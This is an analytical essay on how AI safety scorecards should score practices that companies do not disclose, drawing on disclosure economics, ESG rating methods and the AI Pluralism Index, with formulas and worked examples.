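Suppose p is the share of companies that have a practice and d is the share of those that disclose it. A rater who must guess whether a silent company has the practice should guess "yes" only when p(1 − d) is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when d is below 2 − 1/p. For a practice that 70% of companies have, the cut-off is about 57%. For a practice that half of companies or fewer have, "no" is always at least as good a guess, however little companies disclose. Scoring silence as zero is therefore least likely to be wrong for rare practices, and most likely to be wrong for practices that nearly every company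 has but few disclose.

Unfortunately, raters know neither p nor d. They see only the share of companies with published evidence, s = pd. Putting s into the formula gives

P(practice | silence) = (p − s) / (1 − s).

In the White House study, three of 16 companies earned the point for limiting access to model weights based on evidence, so s is about 0.19. If p, the share of companies that really limit access, is 30%, the chance that a silent company does so is about 14%. If p is 90%, the chance is about 88%. The study's marks fit both values of p equally well, and collecting more public documents of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. A rater needs separate evidence about p, for example from a confidential survey or from former employees. Large technology companies ordinarily limit access to valuable files, so p is probably closer to 90% for them.

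The value of d also varies between companies. A blank from IBM, which answered almost every question in Stanford's 2025 index, is better evidence of absence than a blank from Midjourney, which disclosed very little. A rater who estimated each company's practices as accurately as possible would therefore give Midjourney more credit for the same blank. This would create a bad incentive, because a company could raise its estimated score by publishing less about everything. The zero-credit rule avoids this by treating every blank the same, which makes the scores somewhat less accurate.

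The assumption that companies without a practice always stay silent isn't quite true either. xAI disclosed that it doesn't test for nuclear dangers, and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing. If a is the chance that a company without the practice admits it, then among silent companies the odds of having the practice are

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − d) / (1 − a)].

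With p = 0.7, d = 0.9 and a = 0.5, the chance that a silent company has the practice rises from 19% to 32%, because half of the companies without it have said so. If a equals d, silence carries no information. If a is larger than d, silence makes it more likely that the company has the practice. That can happen where the law punishes companies for hiding problems. When companies must report security breaches, for instance, the lack of a report is some evidence that no breach occurred.

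### The argument that everyone should speak

An economic argument holds that d should be close to 1, in which case a blank nearly always means absence. Imagine five companies whose products have qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers pay what they expect the quality to be and can check any claim for free, so nobody lies. Each company can state its quality or say nothing.

1. If all five say nothing, buyers pay the average, which is 3. Companies 4 and 5 would earn more by stating their quality, so they do.
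2. Buyers now know that a silent company is 1, 2 or 3, and pay 2. Company 3 does better by speaking.
3. Only companies 1 and 2 are still silent, and buyers pay 1.5. Company 2 speaks.
4. Company 1 is alone, and its silence reveals its quality as clearly as a statement would.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, found that it works even with a single seller whom buyers have never met. In his example, a seller has a box that could hold zero to 100 apples. If the seller leaves the box unlabelled, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a label that promises at least six apples means exactly six. Buyers assume the worst consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller's best response is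 to state the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can reveal or conceal each piece of data he has about a product, but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

Most indicators on a safety scorecard have only two values, so unravelling would take one step. Every company with the practice would publish it, d would equal 1, and the formula would give zero for the companies that published nothing. A rater who treats a zero as proof that the practice is absent is in effect assuming that unravelling has finished.

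The usual moral defence of the rule, that it gives companies a reason to publish, is hard to reconcile with complete unravelling, because companies would then already have published all their good practices. Grossman used his result to ask when society needs laws that force sellers to disclose, in addition to laws against lying. Under his conditions, a law against lying is enough.

Scoring undisclosed practices as absent is easier to defend as an attempt to start the unravelling, in which companies disclose because silence counts against them. The rater acts as the sceptical buyer by announcing in advance that silence will earn nothing, whatever the rater believes about a company's actual practices. But buyers in Grossman's model can pay less when a seller stays silent, while a rater can only publish a lower score.

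Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the salesman says nothing useful and the buyer ignores whatever he says. Neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unnatural, since a buyer would hardly ignore a precise and relevant fact. It seems more plausible with scorecards. A company that expects no customer to act on its score has little reason to disclose more, and customers get little use from a scorecard full of blanks.

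### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling also needs claims that buyers can verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim that is easy to make but too vague to test. xAI's one-line assurance about its information security has the same problem. Grossman adds that, where checking is free, buyers would treat a seller who refused to guarantee a claim as if he had said nothing. By that standard, raters are often too generous, because they give points for statements nobody guarantees.

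Grossman argues that sellers can offer warranties when quality is hard to verify. A car buyer can't inspect how well the factory built the engine but can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is good can therefore afford to promise repairs. Similarly, a lawyer can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss instead of explaining every past case. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them.

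An AI company could offer a similar warranty by agreeing to pay a penalty if thieves copied its model weights. But a warranty depends on an event that both sides can see, and a thief might copy the weights without anyone noticing. No company could pay for the worst outcomes either, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Warranties would work better for smaller, more visible failures, such as missing a promised date for a safety report.

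Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can rarely verify this for an AI company. A safety document with ten good test results looks the same whether the company ran ten tests or fifty.

His second model covers a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes each of the others is no better than the weakest fact reported. If a company publishes five results from a set of 15 comparable tests, a reader who reasons this way should assume the other ten were no better than the worst of the five. A salesman who reports fewer facts than the buyer has time for fares much worse, because the buyer assumes the worst about the missing ones. This supports sending companies a questionnaire. A company may leave something out of a model card only because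 it thought other things were more important, but that doesn't explain a skipped question, because the questionnaire has space for the answer.

### When speaking costs something

Disclosure usually costs a firm something, and in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modeled the effect of that cost. In his model, a manager knows something about a firm's value and chooses whether to disclose it. According to Zhu's slides on the model, *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), the cost of disclosure leads the manager to release news above a certain threshold and withhold everything below it.

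Suppose that speaking costs each of the five companies 1.2, perhaps because competitors learn something useful. When all five are silent, buyers pay 3, so company 5 gains by speaking and keeps 3.8. Buyers then pay 2.5 for the others, so company 4 also speaks and keeps 2.8. Buyers now pay 2 for companies 1, 2 and 3. Company 3 would keep only 1.8 if it spoke, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Buyers understand all this, but they still can't tell the decent company 3 from the bad company 1, so they pay the same for both.

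On a yes-or-no indicator, let v be what a company gains from earning the point and c be what it loses by publishing the practice. Under the zero-credit rule, a company that doesn't disclose a practice gets no point, so a company with the practice publishes it if v is greater than c. Raters can raise v a little by making their scorecard more influential, but they can often do more if they lower c by asking whether a safeguard exists and not how it works. Where c stays above v whatever the rater does, the rule will keep lowering the scores of companies that have the practice without changing what they publish.

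Disclosure is also riskier for some companies than for others. A developer facing copyright lawsuits, for instance, risks more by describing its training data. Two companies' blanks on the same indicator can therefore mean different things, even when both companies know about the scorecard and care about their scores.

### When the company may not know

In the apple example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers might withhold nonproprietary information, meaning information whose release would not change the firm's future earnings before senior managers' pay is deducted. One explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information to release. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaches this model alongside Verrecchia's, after the basic unravelling argument.

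Suppose each of the five companies has only a 50% chance of knowing its own quality, and buyers can't tell which ones know. Companies that don't know stay silent, and their average quality is 3. A company that knows its quality is 1 or 2 can stay silent too and be mistaken for one of them. Buyers who account for this pay about 2.6 for a silent company's product, so companies that know their quality is 3 or higher disclose it. Even though disclosure is free and buyers are fully rational, the two worst companies can still sell their products for more than they are worth.

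Ignorance is hardly an excuse for silence about most safety practices. Managers can easily find out whether their company has a whistleblowing policy or a team that watches for insider threats, and outsiders know this. The excuse is much stronger for test results. If a company publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, it may have found a worrying answer or may never have tested for it.

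A company that fears what a safety test would show can skip the test and truthfully say that it doesn't know how dangerous its model is. But it can't plausibly say that it doesn't know whether it ran the test. Raters can therefore remove the advantage of not testing by giving separate scores for running the test and for its result, as the White House study and the AI Safety Index do in different ways.

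Some blanks could also occur because the employee who fills in a rater's survey at a large company doesn't know what the security team does. Giving companies a week to correct their draft scores, as Stanford's team does, should catch some of these.

### When the audience is too trusting

Costs and ignorance can stop unravelling even when everyone reasons well. Jin, Luca and Martin tested in the laboratory whether people reason as the theory requires. In their game, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either reveal it to a receiver or send a blank message, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is. The sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the true number.

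This situation is almost the same as that of the five companies. The usual obstacles are absent, since revealing the number is free and the receiver knows that the sender has seen it. If both players reason as Grossman and Milgrom predict, senders reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers guess 1 whenever they see a blank.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that players didn't behave this way. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Receivers generally guessed too high when a number was withheld, and many kept doing so unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who said they expected high guesses withheld more, and their expectations were right on average, so withholding a low number was sensible.

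To see why a little trust is enough to stop the unravelling, suppose receivers guess 2.5 when they see a blank. A sender with a 3 does better by revealing it, but a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. Blanks then come from senders with a 1 or a 2, whose average is 1.5, and receivers guess a full point too high each time. (The guess of 2.5 is invented for illustration.)

Grossman stressed that buyers need no experience with the seller, since they can work out what silence means from the seller's motives. The experiment suggests that many people do need experience. Readers of safety scorecards get very little, because they seldom find out whether a company that said nothing had the practice. They may also do worse than the players in the experiment, who knew that the sender held a number and was free to reveal it, because someone reading a model card may not notice that a test is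 missing.

There is similar evidence from supermarkets, where the economist Alan Mathios compared sales of salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. While labels were voluntary, low-fat dressings carried them and most of the fattier ones didn't. The unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat content. Once every bottle had to carry a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about a missing label, even though conditions strongly favoured unravelling, as fat is easy to measure and a label costs little to print.

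This study is useful to raters because it shows that what a missing label revealed depended on the question. A rater who scored dressings only on whether they were low in fat could have given every unlabelled bottle a zero and been right nearly every time, but the scores would have shown almost nothing about which of those bottles were worst. A safety scorecard that gives zeros to five silent companies has the same problem, even when all five zeros are correct, because some of those companies may be much further from having the practice than others.

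### Zero as a correction

If readers are too trusting of companies that don't disclose their practices, a score of zero could correct their mistake. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists discuss research, concludes from the laboratory findings that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A scorecard can do this by showing what a company has left out and lowering its score. A neutral label such as "not disclosed" may not be enough, since receivers in the experiment could see that the message was blank and still guessed too high.

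Whether scoring silence as zero brings readers closer to the truth depends again on d. Suppose 70% of companies have a practice, and a trusting reader ignores silence and so gives a silent company a 70% chance of having it. If nine in ten companies with the practice publish it, the true chance is 19%. The trusting reader's estimate is then 51 points too high, while a reader who accepts the zero is only 19 points too low, so the zero helps. If one in ten publishes it, the true chance is 68%. The trusting reader is then almost exactly right, and accepting the zero would leave the reader 68 points too low.

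In general, a reader who takes the zero literally ends up closer to the truth than one who ignores silence only if

d > 1 / (2 − p).

If 70% of companies have a practice (p = 0.7), more than about 77% of them must publish it. This threshold falls towards 50% for rare practices. Public bug bounties probably meet it, but limits on access to model weights probably don't.

Real readers probably fall somewhere between these two extremes, and nobody in the experiment was reading a scorecard. But readers who are too trusting when a company is silent may also be too trusting of ratings. A zero is supposed to help these readers, yet they may be the most likely to read it as a finding that the company has no such practice.

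A rater could give readers some of the feedback that the laboratory players needed. Each new edition could list the items that companies had left blank in the previous edition but had since filled in, and record whether each practice had existed at the time. If many old zeros on an indicator turned out to be wrong, readers would know to discount the new ones. The list would be incomplete, since the most secretive companies would never appear on it, and a company could claim without proof that it had the practice all along. But it would give the rater a low-end estimate of how often zeros on each indicator are wrong.

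## Sustainability ratings: decades of scoring missing data

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to compare companies on matters such as emissions, workplace safety and board independence. Like the people who score AI companies, the firms that produce these ratings must decide how to score what companies don't disclose, but on a much larger scale. The financial data company S&P Global has run its assessment since 1999, and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) has scores going back to 2002. Each covers more than 13,000 companies, many of which leave gaps in their disclosures. The raters fill these gaps in different ways, and academics have measured some of the effects.

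### LSEG: silence counts as zero

LSEG inherited its older scoring model from Refinitiv, a data company it bought in 2021. *LSEG D&A ESG Scores Methodology* (LSEG, 2026) describes the model's current rules. The model uses 186 measures, many of them yes-or-no questions such as whether a company has a water efficiency policy. If LSEG finds nothing relevant in the company's public documents, the answer defaults to zero. Silence also earns zero on questions where "yes" is the bad answer, so a company has to publicly deny the bad practice to get the point. The one exception is that LSEG assumes a company doesn't operate in certain critical countries unless it says it does, much as the Future of Life Institute assumes a company's model weights are private unless it says otherwise.

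LSEG then turns the answers into a percentile rank within the company's industry or, for governance, its country:

score = (companies with a worse value + half of those with the same value) / companies with a value

The formula counts the company itself among those with the same value. Suppose three of ten companies in an industry publish a water policy. Those three get (7 + 1.5) / 10, or 85%, and the seven silent ones get 3.5 / 10, or 35%. If nine of the ten publish a policy, the nine get 55% and the silent one gets 5%. A silent company scores higher when most of its industry is silent, but it trails the companies that publish by 50 points in both cases. For comparing two companies in the same industry, the formula therefore penalizes silence as much as a plain zero would.

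LSEG treats numeric measures differently, ranking a company on a figure such as its emissions only if the company reports one. The worst polluter of ten that report still scores 5%. If a missing figure earns nothing, that polluter scores slightly higher by publishing its number than by hiding it.

LSEG claims that its scores have "minimal company size and transparency biases", but says in the same summary that a company loses marks if it doesn't report data. LSEG can partly reconcile these statements by giving more weight to the subjects that matter most in each industry, so that a bank loses little by not reporting on water. However, this weighting doesn't reduce the penalty for missing data on major subjects.

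In March 2026 LSEG introduced a second model with about 220 indicators and a fixed scale from 0 to 5. A company with no published data still gets zero on an indicator, and LSEG uses no estimates (*LSEG ESG Scores Methodology*, LSEG, 2026). The new model improves on the first by giving separate points on some subjects for disclosure and performance. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing what share of its business has a certified health and safety system, and another if the share is 100%. Stanford's transparency index gives points only for disclosure, and the White House study gives a single point that mixes disclosure and performance.

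LSEG labels the bottom of the new scale "Not engaging" and describes a company there as one that provides little or no information and shows "no observable evidence" of ESG practices. That description allows for practices the company hasn't disclosed, but a user who sees only the label may think the company does nothing.

### S&P Global and others: estimating the answer

S&P Global also used to score unanswered questions as zero. Its *How our approach to ESG Scores is evolving* (2023) announced two scores. The CSA Score, named after the company's Corporate Sustainability Assessment, keeps the zeros, while the ESG Score replaces some of them with modelled values. Customers can switch between the two with a toggle on the same page, according to S&P Global's user guide, *ESG Scores*.

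S&P Global requires public information for more than 40% of its questions, and a company gets no points on them if it discloses nothing. Companies can answer the rest with internal documents. If a company doesn't, S&P estimates its score but leaves out the points for transparency. An AI scorecard could likewise separate practices that companies should disclose publicly from those they need only show the rater. A whistleblowing policy, for example, would belong in the first group, and the detection of insider threats in the second.

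The model itself, as S&P Global writes it in its methodology document, is

s_fq = μ_q + α_f β_q + ε_fq

This is the form of a one-factor statistical model. In the usual reading, s_fq is the score of firm f on question q, μ_q is the average score on that question, α_f is the firm's general quality, β_q is how closely the question follows that quality, and ε_fq is the error. The model estimates a firm's missing scores from its scores on other questions. For example, if the average on a question is 40 and β_q is 0.5, a firm whose general quality is 20 points above average would get an estimate of 50, and one 20 points below would get 30.

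Estimating a missing score from a company's other scores is more accurate than assigning zero if good companies tend to be good at everything. It also encourages companies to withhold bad answers. A company with an estimated score of 50 benefits from not disclosing if its true answer would score 10, and if enough companies do this, those that don't disclose will on average be worse than their estimates. Denying them transparency points reduces the incentive, but a company with a sufficiently bad answer still gains by withholding it.

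Other firms go further in estimating missing data. MSCI (2025), which rates companies for investors, offers "indicative" scores that it calculates from the ratings of similar companies. Clarity AI covers over 37,000 organisations and uses machine learning to estimate missing data points from more than 300 features of a company. Integrum ESG, a smaller provider, can fill gaps with averages, but it leaves this option off by default and tells users when it has used an average. It calls the value of these ratings to an investor "debatable".

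### ISS STOXX: the lowest grade with a warning attached

ISS STOXX, which advises investors, does not use models to fill in missing data, but it tells readers how much information it has. Its *Corporate Rating Methodology and Research Process* gives an indicator without relevant information a D-, or 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. The absence of scandals doesn't earn a good mark, whereas some reviewers for the AI Safety Index cited the lack of reported retaliation in favour of companies that disclosed little.

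Alongside the grade, ISS STOXX publishes a Transparency Level, the share of indicators for which it has evidence, weighted by importance. Suppose a company has evidence on 23% of the indicators by weight and earns the top mark of 4 on all of them. The rest score 1, so its overall score is 0.23 × 4 + 0.77 × 1 = 1.69, a D+. A company that discloses everything but has poor practices could also average 1.69. Both would get a D+, but the first company's Transparency Level would be "Low" and the second's "Very High". The AI Safety Index, which gives both DeepSeek and xAI an F, could add such a figure without changing how reviewers grade.

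ISS STOXX also uses the law to fill some gaps in disclosure. If more than 80% of a company's employees work in countries with high standards on a subject, such as non-discrimination or health and safety management, the company can get credit even if it has written nothing about it. ISS STOXX acknowledges that this helps some companies that disclose little. The Future of Life Institute reasons similarly about watermarking in China, but ISS STOXX has a written threshold and a list of eight indicators, so a company can predict how the rule applies to it.

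### CDP: from an F to "Did not disclose"

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that sends companies an environmental questionnaire on behalf of investors. It asked over 43,000 organisations to respond this year (CDP, 2026). For years it gave an F to those that didn't answer or gave too little information. In 2022, more than 29,500 firms received an F and just over 330 received the top grade, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022).

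A footnote in CDP's *Scoring Introduction 2023* (2023) warned that an F "does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship". Most people who see an F next to a company's name have not read the footnote, and the other grades, from D- to A, do reflect what the company has told CDP about its conduct. CDP (2024) still used the F. For 2026, CDP replaces it with "Did not disclose", which gives readers the footnote's information next to the company's name.

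CDP is stricter with companies that answer only in part. An unanswered question scores zero, and for certain key questions CDP counts the blank as zero out of more points than the question is worth. Suppose a company has 40 of 60 points on the other questions and leaves a four-point key question blank. An ordinary zero would give it 40 out of 64, or 62.5%. If CDP counted the blank as zero out of six, the company would have 40 out of 66, or 60.6%. Leaving the question blank would then lower the score more than the worst possible answer, which gives a company a reason to admit a gap. None of the AI scorecards penalizes blanks this way.

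The penalty is reasonable because CDP has asked the question directly, and the company has chosen to skip it. It would be unfair if raters searched websites instead, since the company may not know that anyone is looking for the answer. CDP also avoids judging what it hasn't seen, describing its score as a measure of disclosure quality and maturity "rather than absolute environmental performance".

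### Ranking Digital Rights

The closest predecessor of the AI scorecards is Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme long based at the Washington think tank New America. It rates internet and telecommunication companies on how well their published policies protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. Its first index, in 2015, covered 16 companies, and Google scored highest, at 65%. Kogen's study of how activists use ratings was about the 2018 edition.

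Researchers break each indicator into elements and give each element 100 for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. They record "no disclosure found" separately from "no", though both score zero, so that readers can tell a company that says nothing from one that admits a gap. They also leave out elements that don't apply to a company, as the White House study could have done with Inflection's watermarking marks.

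The programme even rates disclosure about internal security. One indicator measures whether a company discloses that it limits and monitors its employees' access to users' information, which is almost the same as the White House indicator on access to model weights.

For most of its other indicators, a zero for nondisclosure is easier to defend than it is on an AI safety scorecard. Publishing a rule for deleting posts is part of the practice, because users cannot rely on the rule or contest a decision under it if they have never seen it. An AI company's secret testing for biological weapons risks, by contrast, can still make the public safer.

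Published policies don't guarantee future conduct. In April 2022 Twitter was rated first among 14 large digital platforms, with 56%. Elon Musk bought the company that October and laid off about half its staff within weeks. The rating had correctly described Twitter's published policies, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast of how the company would treat its users.

### Do large companies score higher because they report more?

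A company needs staff to write policies, collect figures and answer questionnaires, so a rating that gives no credit for undisclosed information should favour companies that can afford those staff. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, tested this on Thomson Reuters' ASSET4 ratings, a predecessor of LSEG's older model. They found that a company's score was positively correlated with its size, its resources for providing ESG data, and the amount of data available about it.

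*Size Bias in Refinitiv ESG Data* (2023), by Dobrick and two of the three researchers, again found that larger companies scored higher, although the provider had by then revised its method. This casts doubt on LSEG's claim that the bias is minimal.

But a correlation between size and score doesn't prove bias. A company with 100,000 employees needs a formal safety system more than a company with 50 does, and its system may well be better. Drempetic and colleagues explain their result by legitimacy, meaning that large companies face more public pressure to show that they behave acceptably. That pressure could improve a company's conduct, its reports or both. Separating the two effects would require a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on what companies write, such as accident records from a regulator.

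Some raters adjust for company size. ISS STOXX relaxes some requirements for companies with fewer than 500 employees and less than $500 million in revenue, and generally doesn't expect them to have certified management systems. Applying this rule to AI would be a mistake, because a startup with 200 employees can train a model dangerous enough to need strong protection, and the harm from a stolen model doesn't depend on the size of the company. In AI, the bias also seems to depend on willingness to take part as much as on size, since companies that prepare their own reports for Stanford's index score higher than those that don't.

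### More disclosure, more disagreement

Ratings from different ESG providers often conflict. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six providers, including MSCI, S&P Global and Refinitiv. Correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on how companies compare.

"Aggregate Confusion" (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) sorts sustainability raters' hundreds of indicators into common categories and divides the disagreement between raters into three parts. Differences in measurement, where raters judge the same subject by different indicators, account for 56%. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Differences in scope, where one rater covers a subject that another ignores, account for 38%, and differences in weights for 6%.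 The treatment of missing data affects measurement, but the study doesn't isolate its share. The study also found signs that a rater's overall opinion of a company influences its scores on particular subjects, which is a reason to worry about reviewers who score undisclosed practices by reputation.

LSEG cites this paper as background to its new model and mentions a demand for ratings to converge. But LSEG scores undisclosed data as zero while S&P Global estimates it, so the two firms will keep giving different scores to a company that doesn't disclose its data, even if they agree on everything else.

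*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. To check whether disclosure was the cause, the researchers compared companies that became subject to compulsory disclosure with others over the same period. Disagreement rose for the affected companies too. Raters disagreed more about outcomes, such as accident rates, than about policies.

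Sustainability raters tend to disagree more about companies that disclose more, probably because they have more to interpret. If several raters give zero for silence, they will agree on a silent company whether or not they are right. Once the company publishes its accident rate, one rater may compare it with the industry and another with last year's figure. Two AI scorecards that both put DeepSeek near the bottom therefore only weakly confirm each other, because both are scoring the same missing documents. If AI companies publish more, scorecards may disagree more, and a rater shouldn't take that as a sign that the disclosure has failed.

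### Are estimates better than zeros?

Emissions data allow a direct test of estimates, since some companies report their emissions and data firms estimate the rest. *Do Corporate Carbon Emissions Data Enable Investors to Mitigate Climate Change?* (Kalesnik, Wilkens and Zink, 2022) found that estimated figures were at least 2.4 times less effective than reported ones at identifying the worst emitters. Estimates ought to work well for emissions, because a steel plant's output is a good guide to how much it emits. No visible feature of an AI company is a comparable guide to whether it watches for insider threats.

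*Environmental, Social, Governance Scores and the Missing Pillar* (Sahin, Bax, Czado and Paterlini, 2022) treats missing information in Refinitiv's data as a fourth pillar beside the usual three, instead of filling the gaps. It chooses the weights so that the combined score tracks how risky each company is for investors, so it is unsurprising that the new scores had a stronger relationship with risk than the original ones. Financial risk is also different from good conduct. Still, the study supports treating a gap differently from a bad answer.

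In its announcement, S&P Global presents modelling as a way to make assessments more complete but gives no evidence that the modelling is accurate. The obvious test is to hide some of the answers companies gave, estimate them, and compare, but a poor method can pass it. Suppose 40 of 100 companies answer a question and 36 of them have the practice, while only 15 of the 60 silent companies have it. An estimate based on the answers will be about 90% for every company. It will look accurate when tested on the 40 companies that answered, but the correct figure for the silent companies is 25%. Only information about the silent companies, such as reports later required by law, can show whether the estimates were accurate.

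### What a dozen AI companies can borrow

Some of these methods would suit AI companies badly, as the White House study's indicator on limiting access to model weights shows. Three of the 16 companies earned the point on evidence. The table shows the results of treating the other 13 in different ways.

| Treatment | Score for each of the 13 | Average for all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zero | 0% | 19% |
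| LSEG's percentile formula | 41% | 50% |
| Average of companies that disclosed | 100% | 100% |
| No score without disclosure | none | 100%, from three companies |

Filling in missing data from similar companies gives every company full marks, because companies publish only good news on this subject. The percentile formula always gives an average of 50%, so it could never show the industry improving.

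The small number of AI companies is another obstacle. S&P Global has an average of about 210 companies in each of its 62 industries. Its type of model needs two values for every question and one for every company, so fitting it to the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators and nine companies would mean estimating 83 values from 333 possible marks, many of them blank. When fewer than ten companies in an industry report, LSEG uses global figures to calculate performance thresholds. The index covers only nine companies, and there is no wider population of AI developers to draw figures from.

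AI raters also lack the compulsory reports that ESG raters can increasingly use. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and the European Union requires some large companies to report on sustainability in a standard format. Even so, LSEG does not extend its new scores to years before 2022, partly because too few companies had disclosed data on newer subjects such as biodiversity. By that standard, a rater of AI companies might decline for now to score the security of model weights and instead list what each company has published. AI companies also differ extremely in how open they are, so a model trained on IBM's answers would predict xAI's poorly.

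The practices that don't depend on large numbers of companies transfer more easily to AI ratings. ISS STOXX's coverage figure, CDP's "Did not disclose" and Ranking Digital Rights' distinction between "no" and "no disclosure found" would work for nine companies or even one. So would S&P Global's two scores, though the second would need something better than a statistical model to fill the gaps.

ESG raters also increasingly have to explain their rules for missing data. LSEG's documents are part of its disclosures under a European Union regulation on ESG ratings. In a statement about a voluntary code of conduct, MSCI (2024) says that its methodologies explain, where applicable, "how the absence of information was treated". The White House study and SaferAI already explain this. The AI Safety Index leaves the decision to each reviewer. Its publisher could start by asking the reviewers to agree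 on a rule and printing it beside the grades.

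## The AI Pluralism Index: reporting a range instead of a zero

The AI Pluralism Index rates AI developers on how much the people affected by their systems can shape those systems. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 conference paper by Mushkani, explains the method and reports a first set of scores. When the raters find no evidence on a yes-or-no indicator, they mark it as unknown. They then calculate the developer's score in three ways, so readers can see how much it depends on what the raters assume about the unknown indicators.

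Mushkani groups the index's indicators into four equally weighted pillars: participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Some of the indicators would also fit in a safety rating, such as whether a developer lets outsiders attack its models to find flaws, gives whistleblowers an independent channel, and explains what went wrong after an incident.

### What counts as evidence

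Mushkani accepts only dated, public documents with a lasting web address. He excludes material behind a login, a paywall or a confidentiality agreement, press reports with no original document behind them, and private assurances to the project team. A company could therefore explain a practice to the raters privately in detail and get no credit, whereas an answer to the Future of Life Institute's survey can count.

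A document must also show that the practice has consequences. A public consultation earns credit only if the developer publishes what it did with the comments, and an advisory body needs a published charter, a list of members and some output. These requirements make a mark easy to check and harder to fake, but they also produce more blanks, because a consultation may well have changed a developer's plans without anyone writing down how.

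Weaker evidence can earn half a point. In a longer version of the paper from 2025, Mushkani gives examples of the scale. For outside red-teaming, a developer gets 1 for recurring exercises with participants from several regions, full reports and evidence of resulting changes. It gets 0.5 for one-off events, exercises in a single region or limited documentation, and 0 if there was no outside involvement. Half a point can therefore mean that the exercise was small, or that it was thorough but poorly documented. Partial credit reduces documentation bias, but the score still mixes what a company does with how well it documents it.

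### Three scores and a coverage figure

Take one pillar with n indicators. Suppose the raters find evidence on k of them, and let T be the total of the marks on those k indicators, each between 0 and 1. Then

lower bound = T / n

known-only score = T / k

upper bound = (T + n − k) / n

coverage = k / n

The lower bound counts every unknown as zero, as the zero-credit rule does. The upper bound counts unknowns as full marks, and the known-only score leaves them out. Mushkani averages the four pillar scores to get each overall score.

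The known-only score never falls outside the two bounds. The distance between the bounds is (n − k) / n, or 1 minus the coverage. A developer with 30% coverage therefore has a range 70 points wide, whatever its marks are.

An invented example shows how much the treatment of unknowns matters. A scorecard has ten yes-or-no indicators. Company A has published evidence on eight, showing that it meets six and lacks two. Company B has published evidence on three, showing that it meets all three.

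| Treatment of unknowns | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero credit (lower bound) | 60% | 30% | A |
| Half credit | 70% | 65% | A |
| Known-only | 75% | 100% | B |
| Full credit (upper bound) | 80% | 100% | B |
| Range | 60–80% | 30–100% | unclear |
| Coverage | 80% | 30% | – |

One formula produces all of these scores. If r is the share of a company's unknowns that the rater counts as met, then

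score = lower bound + r × (1 − coverage)

The zero-credit rule sets r at 0, half credit at 0.5 and the upper bound at 1. The known-only score sets r at the company's own record on the indicators with evidence, which is 75% for A and 100% for B. B does so well on this score because the rater has in effect assumed that it would do as well on the seven indicators it never mentioned as on the three it chose to publish. A rater who fills blanks with estimates from a statistical model, as S&P Global does, is also choosing r.

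The two companies tie at 72% when r is 0.6, so B is ahead if more than 60% of the unknown practices exist, and A is ahead if fewer do. That share could easily be above 60% for blanks on access to model weights, and it is probably far below 60% for blanks on public bug bounties.

Half credit puts A five points ahead, but that lead is close to a guess. If each unknown practice had a 50% chance of being in place, A would have more practices than B only half the time, B would have more about a quarter of the time, and they would tie otherwise. Reporting 30–100% for B is less convenient than reporting 65%, but it makes this uncertainty visible.

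### How companies could game each score

Suppose company A takes down the two documents that reveal its gaps. It still has six practices and now has evidence on six indicators. Suppose also that company B publishes a fourth practice it had not disclosed.

| Treatment of unknowns | A before | A after hiding two gaps | B before | B after publishing a fourth practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero credit | 60% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
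| Half credit | 70% | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| Known-only | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Range | 60–80% | 60–100% | 30–100% | 40–100% |

The known-only score is by far the easiest to game. Company A gains 25 points by deleting two web pages, and Company B gains nothing by being more open. A company that published a single good practice and nothing else would score 100%. Such deletions are plausible, since xAI deleted a paragraph about a worrying government test result from its Grok 4 model card within days of publishing it.

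Averaging by pillar makes the problem worse. If a developer has evidence on only one participation indicator and meets it, its known-only score for the whole pillar is 100%, and that pillar counts for a quarter of the overall score.

Half credit also gives companies a reason to hide gaps, because they get half a point for staying silent and none for admitting a gap. A company that publishes nothing scores 50%. Publishing a real practice adds only half a point, compared with a full point under the zero-credit rule.

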